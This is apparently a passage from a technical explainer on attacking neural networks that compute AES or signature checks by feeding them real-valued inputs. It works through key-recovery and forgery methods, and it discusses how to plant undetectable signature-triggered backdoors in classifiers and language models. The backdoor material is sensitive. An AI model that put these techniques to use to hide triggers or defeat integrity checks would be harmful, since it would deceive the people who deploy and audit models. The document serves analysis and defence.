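The attack also works if the network computes XOR as x + k - 2ReLU(x + k - 1), which is correct on all four pairs of bits. The graph of this expression has a peak at x + k = 1, whereas |x - k| has a minimum at x = k. For k = 0, the inputs 0.1 and -0.1 give 0.1 and -0.1. For k = 1, they both give 0.9. Equal ciphertexts therefore indicate a key bit of 1 rather than 0, which the attacker knows because the network's design is public.

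### Does the attack reach longer keys?

AES also has a 192-bit version with 12 rounds and a 256-bit version with 14. Each round key is still 128 bits, so the first one is only part of the key. In AES-192, it gives the first 128 bits, and finding the other 64 by brute force would take up to 2^64 trials. In AES-256, it gives the first half of the key. The second round key is the other half, and guessing it is as hard as breaking AES-128.

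In April 2026, Kim reported recovering the complete key for all three AES key sizes. He attacks the same kind of network with the same comparison of a small step up and a small step down. The attack recovered all 1,000 random keys tested at each size, so the true failure rate for each size is very probably below 0.3%.

According to Kim, the key bit leaks because the two jittered inputs stay in the same linear region of the network for one value of the bit but not for the other. This explanation does not quite fit the XOR of width 1/2 described above, where both inputs lie in the same region whatever the bit is. The equality test still works there because the region's slope is 0 for k = 0 and -2 for k = 1.

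Kwangjo Kim's result for AES-128 agrees with that of Shamir and his co-authors, but his results for longer keys are harder to accept as they stand. In his April paper, he says the attack takes O(128R) queries for R rounds, or 1,792 for AES-256 up to a constant factor. Five months later, Sisung Kim and Lee stated that the known attacks on the unprotected network reach only the first round key, and they needed about 2^39 queries to recover the second round key of AES-256. If both figures described the same kind of attacker, the later attack would need around 300 million times as many queries as the earlier one.

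The likely explanation is that the two papers give the attacker different access. Kim and Lee adopt the model of the EUROCRYPT paper, in which the attacker chooses the plaintext and sees the ciphertext. Kim describes the access only as "real-valued oracle access" in the abstract, but lists "Synthetic Oracle Model" among the keywords and attributes the weakness to exposing an XOR layer that depends on the key. The query count also supports this explanation. An attack on the first XOR takes 128 tests however many rounds follow it, so a query count proportional to R suggests 128 tests in every round, which would require the attacker to feed chosen real numbers directly into each round's key XOR.

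A companion paper, Kim's (2026) *Neural Leakage–based Cryptanalysis of LowMC with Linear Complexity*, supports this reading. It applies the idea to LowMC, a block cipher used in the signature scheme Picnic. Kim probes what he calls a model of neural leakage and settles each key bit by majority vote. Repeating a test and taking a vote is useful when the results are noisy, but an exact AES network gives the same result every time. The LowMC attack also needs only the first round key, because LowMC derives its round keys from the master key by linear operations that the attacker can reverse. The first round key is not enough for AES-256, because it contains no information about the other half of the key.

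Knowing the first round key does not let an attacker test the bits of the second one by one, because the attacker controls only the plaintext. The commenter on Schneier on Security suggested undoing the first round and repeating the test on the next XOR. To test one key bit there, the attacker would have to move a single input of that XOR up and down while the other 127 stay fixed. In the worked example, jittering one plaintext bit changed all eight outputs of the S-box, and the mixing step would then spread the change to three more bytes. The ciphertexts would agree only if all of these changes disappeared together.

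Kim's experiments confirm that the jitter test works reliably wherever an attacker can get real numbers into a key XOR, but they do not establish that an attacker who can only submit plaintexts to an AES-192 or AES-256 network can recover its whole key in a number of queries proportional to the number of rounds.

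## Recovering AES keys through the substitution table when inputs are clipped

Clipping every plaintext entry to the range from 0 to 1 stops the comparison from recovering a key bit from the first XOR. The attacker can then only step into the unit cube, which changes |x - k| by the same amount whether k is 0 or 1.

When inputs are clipped to between 0 and 1, no choice of x makes the XOR alone leak the key. In that range, |x - k| equals x when k = 0 and 1 - x when k = 1, so a key bit of 1 only reflects x about 1/2. The key can leak only if a later layer treats 0 and 1 differently. The S-box does, and Shamir and his co-authors use this difference to recover the whole AES-128 key from a clipped network.

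### Where the S-box absorbs a change

Each S-box output bit is a sum of corner functions. Suppose these functions are narrower than 1 and the attacker moves one input entry slightly away from a bit value. If the output bit is 1, it starts to fall, because the sum includes the corner function for the current input, which was at its peak. If the output bit is 0, it does not change, because the sum omits that function and the functions for neighbouring corners are still zero.

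An output bit therefore changes exactly when its value is 1. All eight bits stay the same only if the S-box outputs 00000000, in which case the ciphertext also stays the same.

Exactly one input byte has this effect. The cipher's specification, NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, defines the S-box as an inversion in a finite field, followed by a linear map on the bits and an XOR with the constant 01100011. All three steps are reversible, so each output byte occurs once, and the standard's inverse table gives 01010010 (52 in hexadecimal) as the input for 00000000. A different constant would only change which byte is absorbing. Any cipher that XORs a key into its input and then applies a reversible table has such an input.

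In the previous attack, the byte 01010010 was a nuisance, because it could hide a key bit of 1. Here it is the signal. The attacker tries all 256 values of one plaintext byte and, for each, checks whether a small step in one of its entries changes the ciphertext. When the ciphertext stays the same, the S-box input must be 01010010. That input is the XOR of the plaintext byte and the key byte, so

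key byte = plaintext byte XOR 01010010.

A network that decrypts has the same weakness. Its first XOR feeds the inverse S-box, which outputs 00000000 for the input 01100011. The attacker uses 01100011 as the constant instead and obtains the last round key.

### One key byte in numbers

In this example, the key byte is 10100111 and the S-box corner functions have width 1/2. The attacker lowers the first entry of the plaintext byte from 1 to 0.9, which clipping does not change. The table compares the correct key byte with a candidate that differs from it in the last bit.

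| | Right candidate | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext byte | 11110101 | 11110100 |
| S-box input before the step | 01010010 | 01010011 |
| S-box output before the step | 00000000 | 11101101 |
| First S-box input entry after the step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S-box output after the step | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0.8 |

For the wrong candidate, the six output bits with value 1 fall to 1 - 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, and the change carries into the later rounds, whereas no values change for the right candidate. The attacker then computes the key byte as 11110101 XOR 01010010 = 10100111.

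Rounding errors do not affect the match because, near the input 01010010, every ReLU in the S-box receives a clearly negative number and outputs exactly 0 both before and after the step.

### The cost for a whole key

The published demonstration by Shamir and his co-authors uses 4,096 pairs of inputs in the clipped case. This matches the predicted number, one pair for each of the 256 candidate bytes at each of the 16 S-boxes. The sample run recovered all 128 key bits from a single base plaintext, with no detected or undetected errors.

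The unclipped cases used 512 pairs, so the attack needed eight times as many pairs with clipping. The 8,192 inputs still fit into one batch of the size used in the paper's speed tests, and the paper's simple AES network encrypts such a batch in about four milliseconds.

Clipping affects the attack on AES far less than the search for a hidden corner, where it raised the number of queries from n to 2^(n-1). The attack on clipped AES is also an exhaustive search, but only over eight bits at a time. Each S-box in the first round depends on one key byte and has its own absorbing input, so the attacker can recover the 16 bytes separately. The work therefore grows with the number of bytes in the round key rather than the number of possible keys.

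A wrong candidate passes the test only if the change disappears later in the cipher. Shamir describes the change as likely to spread all the way to the ciphertext, which experiments support but no theorem proves. If the mixing step passes the change on to four bytes, it disappears only if all four S-boxes that receive those bytes in the second round absorb it. Each does so for one input in 256, so the chance is about 1 in 2^32. With 255 wrong candidates for each of 16 bytes, a rough estimate is that one key in a million would produce a false match. Even then, the attacker would see two matches for the same byte and could repeat the test with different values in the other plaintext bytes.

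### Why the corner width matters

The rule that a 0 output bit stays constant fails at width 1, because corner functions then start to rise right at the neighbouring corners. An output bit that is 0 at the current input and 1 at the neighbouring one therefore starts to change as soon as the attacker takes a step.

In the worked example, flipping the first bit of 01010010 gives 11010010, which the S-box maps to 10110101. With corner functions of width 1, the step of 0.1 would change the output for the right candidate from all zeros to 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1.

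No other input would do better. Along an edge of the cube, the output of a width-1 S-box is a weighted average of the table entries at the two ends. These entries always differ because the S-box is reversible, so moving from any corner along any edge changes at least one output bit, and all 256 candidates would fail the test.

The argument therefore works only if the width w is below 1 and the step is smaller than 1 - w. Shamir states the rule about stable zeros without this condition, and the one corner function written out in the talk, ReLU(x1 - x2 + x3 - 1), has width 1. The demonstration succeeded, which implies that its S-boxes use narrower corner functions, unless the program compares something other than a plaintext and its jittered copy. Kim states a similar condition, c < 1, but for the XOR layer.

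A network's XORs and S-boxes can have different widths. The S-box attack matters when the S-boxes are narrow but the XORs are back-to-back, because a simpler test on single key bits already breaks narrow XORs, whether or not the inputs are clipped.

### A variant for the widest corner functions

Width 1 does not make a clipped network safe, as the following variant shows. The variant follows from the formula for corner functions and does not come from the literature.

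The attacker sets two entries of a plaintext byte to 1/2 instead of taking a small step. The back-to-back XOR leaves both at 1/2, whether the key bits are 0 or 1. Each of the two entries contributes 1/2 to the distance between the S-box input and any corner, so the input is at least 1 away from every corner. A corner function of width 1 or less is 0 at that distance, so the S-box outputs 00000000 for every key.

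The attacker has forced the substitution table's output to be the one that normally belongs to the input 01010010. The rest of the network then computes an ordinary encryption on exact bits, so the ciphertext is the same as for the plaintext byte (key byte XOR 01010010). To find this byte, the attacker encrypts all 256 ordinary values, leaving the other 15 bytes unchanged, and looks for the same ciphertext. With the key byte 10100111, the match again occurs at 11110101.

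The attack recovers the full round key in about 4,100 queries, only 16 of which contain a value other than 0 or 1. It cannot produce a false match, because AES never encrypts two different plaintexts to the same ciphertext under one key. It works at every S-box width up to 1, so a builder who keeps the back-to-back XOR cannot prevent it through the choice of width.

An attacker who can also have a ciphertext decrypted needs only two queries. The first sets all 128 entries to 1/2, the centre of the cube. All 16 S-boxes then output 00000000, and the network returns the ciphertext of a plaintext that equals the first round key XORed with 16 copies of 01010010. The second query decrypts this ciphertext, and XORing the plaintext with the same 16 copies gives the key. A single sum of corner functions also returns 0 at the centre, but here the zeros pass through nine more rounds that depend on the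 key.

### Reaching the second half of an AES-256 key

All of these attacks recover only the first round key, which is half of an AES-256 key.

Attackers who measure a chip's physical emissions also have to recover the key in two halves. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026), which describes an attack on the AES-256 implementation in a microcontroller hacking contest, notes that attacking the first round gives one half of the key and attacking the second round gives the other. The second half need not be much harder for such an attacker to recover, because the measurements also cover the second round. The paper's main attack, on the S-box, does not depend on which round it targets. Someone who queries a neural network sees only the final ciphertext, so any information about the second round must still be detectable there after twelve more rounds.

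Kim and Lee solved this problem in September 2026. They recover the second round key of AES-256 in about 2^39 queries by refining the absorption property of the S-box and combining it with a collision test on chosen plaintexts. A collision means two different inputs with the same ciphertext. Two bit-valued plaintexts can never collide because encryption is reversible, so a collision that involves a real-valued input shows that the network has lost the difference between the two inputs somewhere, probably through absorption in an S-box.

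The second round is much harder to attack than the first because the attacker cannot change a single entry by a small amount just before the second key XOR. Once they know the first round key, they can calculate the plaintext that produces any desired 128 bits at that point, but the first S-box and the mixing step spread any change over a column of four bytes.

The ciphertext stays the same only if all four S-boxes in that column absorb the change. Each needs the input 01010010, so the attacker must find 32 bits together, compared with eight in the first round. Each column has up to 2^32 candidates, so the four columns of the round key have up to 2^34, or about 17 billion. At two queries per candidate, the attacker needs up to 2^35 queries.

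This calculation is again derived from the network's structure, and it assumes corner functions narrower than 1. Kim and Lee's figure is 16 times as high. The difference may come from the width, since at width 1 no S-box input absorbs a small step and the attacker needs a different form of absorption. Either way, the attack's complexity is close to 2^32 because the mixing step links four key bytes.

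Absorption follows from the formula for corner functions, and anyone can check it against the S-box table, but Kim and Lee validated their collision test only empirically. To rule out accidental collisions, a proof would have to show that a change always survives the remaining rounds unless the targeted S-boxes absorb it, and cipher designers have no theory of how AES behaves on real numbers. The attack takes about 2^39 queries, provided the test remains reliable over billions of candidates. The estimate for false matches in the first round gives some reason to expect this, because a change that escapes even one of the four S-boxes spreads to four more in the next round.

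### How large is 2^39?

Without an attack on the second round, someone who knows the first half of an AES-256 key has to search the 2^128 possible values of the other half, which is out of reach for any computer. Kim and Lee need 2^39 queries, or about 550 billion. At its measured speed, the published AES-128 network would process that many in less than three days. A network for AES-256, which has four more rounds, would need about four days at a comparable speed per round.

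The two numbers measure different resources, however. The attacker can run a key search on their own computers with only a few known plaintext-ciphertext pairs, but must send all 2^39 queries to the network that holds the key. An attacker who owns a chip with the network on it can do this. Through an online service that answers 1,000 queries a second, the attack would take more than 17 years, whereas the 8,192 inputs for the clipped AES-128 network would take about eight seconds. A query limit would therefore protect only the second half of an AES-256 key in practice.

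AES-192 lies in between, because the attacker is missing only the first two columns of the second round key. By the same count, the attacker tests 2^32 candidates for each column, or 2^33 in total, instead of up to 2^64.

Attacks limited to bits remain far from any of these figures. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini attack only seven rounds and improve on an earlier attack that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. They exploit the algebraic structure of the S-box, which is an inversion followed by a simple map on the bits. The attack on the clipped network doesn't use that structure and needs only the input that the S-box maps to 00000000.

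## Real-valued inputs that pass a signature check

The attacks on AES all recover a key, but a network that checks digital signatures contains no secret. The signer keeps a private signing key and publishes a verification key, which lets anyone check whether a signature S is valid for a message M. When its inputs are bits, the function VERIFY(M, S) outputs 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise.

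The attacker's goal is therefore to forge a signature, which in Shamir's definition means producing any real-valued S' for which the network outputs 1. This attacker has an advantage over one who queries an AES network, because the verification key and the design are public. The attacker can build a copy of the network, read every intermediate value and search for S' without sending any queries.

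A signature scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can feasibly find a valid signature on a new message. That guarantee covers only bit strings. It extends to the network only if there is a way to turn every S' that the network accepts into a valid signature made of bits, which depends on the network's wiring.

### Four clauses that no bits satisfy

A clause is an OR of variables, some of which may be negated, and a clause list is satisfied if all its clauses are true. The following list is small enough to check by hand:

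(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y).

Each of the four settings of x and y violates exactly one clause. The list therefore has no solution in bits, and a correct network for it must output 0 at every corner.

Suppose the network computes "not x" as 1 - x, each OR as the sum of its two terms, clipped to [0, 1], and the final AND as ReLU(sum - 3).

| (x, y) | x or y | x or not y | not x or y | not x or not y | Sum | Output |
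|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The network is correct on bits but accepts (0.5, 0.5), because two halves add up to 1 in every clause.

Inside the unit square, the output is 1 - 2m, where m is the larger of the distances |x - 1/2| and |y - 1/2|. Its graph is a pyramid that peaks at the centre and falls to 0 along the border. Clipping the inputs does not stop the forgery, since it lies inside the square. If the system accepts whenever the output is above 1/2, it accepts a quarter of the square.

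### An easier problem than the original

With three or more terms per clause, no known method efficiently decides for every list of clauses whether it has a solution in bits. If the variables can be real numbers from 0 to 1, linear programming solves the problem efficiently, because a clipped sum equals 1 whenever its terms add up to at least 1, which makes each clause a linear inequality. If every clause contains at least two different variables, the attacker can satisfy them all by setting every variable to 1/2.

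A real signature check also has to fix some variables, such as the message bits, but this doesn't stop the attack if the check is a list of clauses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that any signature scheme can be brought close to this form. The new signature consists of the old one and a transcript of its verification, including all intermediate bits. The verifier then needs only local checks, each on a few bits, and one large AND. A builder can write each local check as a few clauses.

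The following forgery is derived from this form and does not come from the literature. The attacker starts by filling in the bits of the chosen message. If a clause has only one term left that could make it true, the attacker sets that term to 1, and repeats this until no clause forces another value. The attacker then sets all remaining variables to 1/2. Every clause now contains either a term equal to 1 or at least two terms equal to 1/2, so the network outputs exactly 1.

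The forced values cannot contradict each other, because the message has a valid signature, unknown to the attacker, and every forced bit agrees with that signature and its transcript. Anyone can therefore forge a signature on any message in about the time it takes to read through the clauses, no matter how secure the scheme is when its inputs are restricted to bits.

### The same function with other wiring

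The forgery depends on the clipped sums. Inside the square, the clipped sum for (x or y) equals 1 - ReLU(1 - x - y), which is 1 minus the corner function of the only corner that violates the clause. A natural alternative is to add up the corner functions of the three corners that satisfy it. The two versions give the same results on bits, but at the centre, where all corner functions are 0, the clipped sum gives 1 and the alternative gives 0.

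The first and last clauses together require x and y to differ, while the middle two require them to be equal. A builder could also express this contradiction with two XOR checks, |x - y| and 1 - |x - y|. Their AND is ReLU(|x - y| + 1 - |x - y| - 1), which is 0 everywhere.

| Wiring of the four clauses | Output on bits | A real-valued input that the network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped sums | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) |
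| Sums of corner functions of width 1 | 0 | (7/6, 7/6), outside the square |
| Two XOR checks | 0 | None |

At (7/6, 7/6), the corner function for 11 outputs 4/3. This function appears in three of the four clauses, and their outputs total 4, which makes up for the fourth clause's output of 0.

Clipping the inputs did not protect AES, but it prevents this second forgery and protects any list of local checks built in the same way. Inside the cube, a sum of corner functions of width 1 equals 1 only at a corner that satisfies the check, or on an edge between two such corners. So each check has at most one fractional input, and rounding it either way still satisfies the check. An attacker with an accepted S' could therefore round every fraction to 0 and obtain a valid signature in bits, which the scheme's security rules out.

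Neither the forgery nor this rounding argument covers every circuit. Most verification circuits compute the intermediate values instead of reading them from a transcript. The attacker then controls only the signature and cannot freely set the later values to 1/2. The later gates also receive fractions produced by earlier gates, so rounding the inputs may change the result. Whether a real-valued forgery exists for such a network depends on the particular circuit.

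### A signature check hidden in a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues use a signature check to build a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. The combined model splits its input into data w, a bit y and a signature. If the signature on w and y is valid, y determines the decision. Otherwise, the model uses the classifier's decision.

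With the signing key, the company can turn any application into an approved one by changing at most n + 1 entries, where n is the length of the signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so queries do not reveal the backdoor. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones either. A real-valued forgery would break both guarantees, because it would expose the backdoor and let outsiders use it.

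Shamir's remark that this work considered only inputs of 0 and 1 is partly right. The proof of the main backdoor theorem assumes such inputs, but right after it Goldwasser and colleagues mention that the sign of a real number could encode each bit of the signature. A simpler backdoor in the same paper already uses signs. It divides the input entries into n groups, prescribes whether each group should have an odd or even number of non-negative entries, and triggers when every group matches. If the prescriptions are chosen at random, a given input triggers the backdoor by accident with probability 2^-n. Someone who knows the prescriptions can trigger it by flipping the signs of at most n entries.

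Taking the sign is a discontinuous step, since the bit jumps from 0 to 1 when the entry reaches 0. Goldwasser and colleagues can include it because their networks consist of perceptrons, neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If every entry first goes through such a threshold, real numbers give a forger no advantage, because the signs of the entries in any real-valued forgery give a forgery in bits.

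A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot compute this step. Goldwasser and colleagues write that their simpler construction also works with any other popular machine learning model. But a ReLU network would need a substitute for the sign function, and their proof does not cover one. Shamir's criticism therefore holds for ReLU networks, but not for the perceptron networks in the paper.

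The network also has to apply thresholds to its inputs before it evaluates the clauses. A perceptron can compute (x or y) directly by testing whether x + y is at least 1, and the other three clauses work similarly. At (0.5, 0.5) all four sums equal their thresholds, so a perceptron network without the initial sign step accepts the same false solution as the ReLU network.

### A lattice signature with fractions

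In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a concrete verifier for a lattice-based signature scheme. A valid signature for a given message is a vector of 0s and 1s that solves a system of linear equations modulo a number q. Linear equations are normally easy to solve, but requiring the solution to consist of 0s and 1s makes the problem hard.

The network's first layer uses perceptrons to multiply every message bit by every signature bit. Perceptrons output bits even when their inputs are fractions. A version built with ReLUs could compute the product of a message bit m and a signature bit s as ReLU(m + s - 1). This is correct on bits, but when m = 1 it outputs s unchanged for any s between 0 and 1. The later layers would then check the equations on fractions.

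For example, no bits satisfy 3s1 + 5s2 = 7 modulo 16, because the left side can only be 0, 3, 5 or 8. But the real values s1 = 1 and s2 = 0.8 do, since 3 + 4 = 7. In a full-sized system with many more unknowns than equations, linear algebra can typically find a solution with all entries between 0 and 1. This weakness is again a derivation, and it concerns a ReLU variant that Goldwasser and colleagues did not propose. It shows that replacing one type of neuron with another can remove the restriction that a scheme's security depends on.

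### Signatures in the last digits of a number

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) shows how to hide a signature check even from people who can read the network's weights. The method converts a trained network into a Boolean circuit, adds the backdoor, and obfuscates the circuit so that nobody can feasibly distinguish it from an obfuscated circuit without a backdoor. It then converts the result back into a ReLU network.

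Each input feature is a number between 0 and 1, written as a binary fraction with k digits. The leading digits of all the features form the message. The trailing digits hold the signature and a second secret, so a triggered input looks almost the same as the original.

They consider a simpler trigger, which is a solution to a list of clauses. If the list has no solution, the backdoor is harmless. They reject this idea because solving clause lists is not known to be hard on average. The four-clause example also suggests that even a list without a solution can have a trigger in a ReLU network with clipped sums.

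Truncating a number after k digits is discontinuous, so Kalavasis and colleagues have to replace this step with a steep ramp for each digit when they convert the circuit back. With one feature and one digit, the ramp is 16(x - 1/2), clipped to the range from 0 to 1. It gives 0 for x up to 0.5, 1 for x from 0.5625 upwards, and a fraction in between, such as 0.48 for x = 0.53.

To deal with such fractions, they run the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of features, and output the median of the results. The shifts are spaced so that each feature can produce a fraction in at most one copy. At least n + 1 copies therefore consist of exact bits, and the median lies within the range of their outputs.

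Kalavasis and colleagues introduced the median to make the conversion accurate, but it also blocks real-valued forgeries. If no exact copy contains a valid trigger, all the exact copies give the ordinary classifier's output for almost the same input. These outputs are close together, so the median is close to them too. An input that activates the backdoor must therefore have at least one exact copy with a valid signature, which the attacker could read off as bits. This argument is not in the paper, and it assumes exact arithmetic.

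Although the whole network is continuous, a forger gains no advantage from using real-valued inputs. This protection requires a much larger network. For a 32 x 32 colour image, which has 3,072 features, the network would have to evaluate the circuit 6,145 times.

Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a backdoor for language models whose trigger is hidden in the wording of the prompt. Fractional inputs are not a concern if users can submit only text, because text consists of discrete tokens.

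### A verifier next to the network

The third approach runs the signature check outside the neural network. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels. A decoder extracts them and passes them to a verifier, which replaces the classifier's output if the signature is valid. The pixel values are whole numbers, so the decoder reads their last bits without any continuous step and never passes a fraction to the verifier.

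They tested the attack with two widely used signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a valid Ed25519 signature lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92.29% to 0.80%. On the larger images of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03% with either scheme. The signature had no effect on accuracy if it was even one pixel away from the expected position. Dilithium2 signatures, at about 19,000 bits, were too large for the CIFAR-10 images. Extracting them from ImageNet images increased the total running time to up to 25.8 times that of the smallest classifier alone.

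Ngo and colleagues also use signature checks for protection:

- **Watermarking:** The owner can prove that a model is theirs, because it gives prearranged wrong labels to 100 test images only if valid signatures accompany them. With the signatures, the model matched all these labels. Without them, it matched 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.
- **Authentication:** Users without a valid key receive useless answers. Their accuracy was 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about what random guessing would achieve.
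- **Tracing leaks:** Each of 100 users receives a copy of the model with its own secret labels for the test images. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly and those of other users at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

In these applications, a forgery could support a false claim of ownership or give an outsider free access. Ngo and colleagues avoid real-valued forgeries because their verifier is not a ReLU network. Hardware that can compute only network layers cannot run such a verifier.

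### No known forgery against a standard scheme

Nobody appears to have published a real-valued forgery against a standard signature scheme such as Ed25519 or Dilithium2. Shamir defines the attack and outlines a protected version of VERIFY, but does not demonstrate a forgery. The code he and his co-authors released implements AES, and the attacks Kim and Lee published in September 2026 also target AES.

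One reason may be that there is little to attack. Ngo and colleagues run the standard schemes outside the network, and the other two papers describe theoretical constructions. A convincing demonstration would need a ReLU network that verifies Ed25519 or Dilithium2 signatures entirely in its own layers. If that network used a clause list with clipped sums, the forgery with halves would work immediately. If it computed the verification gate by gate, it is an open question whether an attacker could find a real-valued signature that it accepts.

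## Rounding, clipping and rejecting inputs that are not bits

Every attack described so far sends at least one input entry that is neither 0 nor 1. A network that processed only bits would be as secure as the function it computes, so the obvious defence is to round or reject everything else. Whether this works depends on where it happens, because an ordinary program can do it in one line but a ReLU network cannot do it completely.

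### Why a ReLU network cannot round every input

No continuous function can round perfectly, meaning that it outputs only 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. To see why, take any function f that rounds perfectly and split the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/2. Whether f(1/2) is 0 or 1, one of the halves has output 0 at its left end and 1 at its right end. Halving that interval repeatedly in the same way gives ever shorter intervals with this property, which close in on a single point. Inputs arbitrarily close to that point give both 0 and 1, so f is not continuous there.

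Combining several entries doesn't help, because a straight line joins any two corners of the Boolean cube, and at least one output entry would have to jump somewhere along it.

The builder can narrow the transition zone by making the step steeper. The ramp

ReLU(Lx - L/2 + 1/2) - ReLU(Lx - L/2 - 1/2)

has slope L and rises from 0 to 1 in a zone of width 1/L around x = 1/2. With L = 1, it is ordinary clipping. No function whose slope stays at or below L can have a narrower zone, and a network with finite weights always has a finite slope.

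An attacker who knows L can make the ramp output any value v between 0 and 1 by sending 1/2 + (v - 1/2)/L.

| Slope L | Width of the zone | Input that the ramp turns into 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.6333... |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.504 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.5000004 |

In exact arithmetic, the S-box attack that defeats clipping works for any slope of the ramp, with the same number of queries. The variant that sets two entries to 1/2 needs no adjustment, because the ramp always maps 1/2 to itself.

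A ramp with a narrow transition zone is good enough when the inputs are random. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses such ramps to turn functions on bits into ReLU networks with random real inputs. The weights are of order 1/δ, where δ is the probability that an entry lands in the transition zone. Large enough weights therefore make such entries arbitrarily rare in random inputs, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that contain them.

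Rejecting non-bit inputs inside the network fails for the same reason. A flag that equals 1 on bits and 0 everywhere else would have to jump at 0 and 1, but a continuous flag can only fade as the input moves away from a bit. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues describe a fading term of this kind, which they credit to Daniely and Vardi. The provably secure construction by Shamir and colleagues uses a similar mask to blank out the transition zone.

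### The same limit in digital circuits

Digital circuits face this problem too, because they represent bits as voltages, which vary continuously. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) states that no device can make a discrete decision about a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The name comes from the ass that starves between two bales of hay. Its position after any fixed time depends continuously on where it started. If it starts at either bale it stays there, so from some starting points in between it will not have reached either by that time.

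In a computer that represents 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 5 volts, a circuit that has not settled on either value may output 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. This state, called metastability, can occur when an external device changes a signal just as the computer reads it. *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (Chaney and Molnar, 1973) documented it in flip-flops, which store single bits, and reported that it had caused significant system failures. According to Lamport, the problem went unrecognised for years because engineers did not believe that binary components could produce "1/2's".

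*Metastability-Containing Circuits* (Friedrichs, Lenzen and Függer, 2016) cites a 1981 result by Marino that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability, the undecided state. Lamport gives the intuition that deciding whether one can decide only moves the problem back one level. But a circuit can sometimes contain metastability. An AND gate with a steady 0 on one input outputs 0 even if the other input is metastable, much as a mask blanks out a network's output.

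Computers still work because the probability that a well-designed circuit remains undecided falls exponentially with the time it has to settle. Depth has a similar effect in a ReLU network. Twenty successive ramps of slope 3 have a combined slope of 3^20, which shrinks the undecided zone to less than a billionth. Circuit designers can accept a tiny probability of failure because the troublesome signals arrive by chance, but someone who can choose x exactly can pick a value inside the zone.

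Physical noise would limit how precisely an attacker could choose an input. Lamport points out that random vibrations prevent anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, although a ball could still land there by accident. Similarly, if an analogue machine's noise were much larger than the transition zone, an attacker could hit the zone only occasionally.

### A check in ordinary code

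Before passing a query to the network, a program can compare each entry with 0 and 1 and reject the query if any entry is neither. This takes 128 pairs of comparisons for an AES block. The check stops all the attacks described so far, whatever the corner widths, because it lets the attacker submit only bits.

The check works only if every query passes through it, so the operator must control the input path. The check could also be distributed with the model. Compilers can turn neural networks into executable programs, and *OBSAN* (Chen, Yuan and Wang, 2023) presents a tool that checks such programs for out-of-bound behaviour. Checking that inputs are bits would be simpler than the checks OBSAN performs.

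Some uses rule out a check that the inputs are bits. A backdoor meant to stay hidden among the weights cannot come with a visible line of code that tests for bits. A cipher in the middle of a larger network receives its inputs from other layers, which rarely output exact bits. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* describes a network with AES components in this position. It reconstructs a key from corrupted memory by passing fractional estimates of the key bits from layer to layer. The ordinary S-box table does not accept fractions, so the network uses a trained replacement that is continuous and differentiable. This network has no secret of its own to protect, but it shows why a check can be unworkable, since the check would reject the fractional values that the S-box has to process.

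### Whether the attacker is realistic

Shamir compares real-valued queries to side-channel attacks, in which attackers measure, for example, a chip's power consumption. A cipher's definition mentions neither real-valued inputs nor power consumption, but cryptographers take side-channel attacks seriously because real chips leak information through the power they consume. By the same logic, an attacker facing an analogue computer should be free to send any value the computer can process, and Shamir calls a restriction to bits unreasonable.

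Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier on Security, disputed the premise in February 2025 because all current neural networks are, he said, digital and their "real numbers" are a sparse, countable set. He argued that noise, distortion and bias would make a network built from analogue amplifiers fail before it reached even a small size.

Robinson's objection is right about current hardware but does not stop the attacks. The 32-bit floating-point format has about four billion values, and an attacker needs only a few of them, such as 0.1 and -0.1. The attack code published by Shamir and his co-authors recovers keys on ordinary digital machines.

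Digital hardware makes the defence easier because it can run the check. When a network sits behind an ordinary web service, the attacks therefore work more because the operator left out the check than because the weakness is unavoidable. Shamir's attacker is realistic where a check would have to sit between layers, where it would reveal a hidden function, or where the hardware cannot run one.

### Photonic and analogue chips

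The hardware case depends on Shamir's forecast about photonic chips. Companies demonstrated several in 2026, but the systems closest to the market surround the optics with digital electronics:

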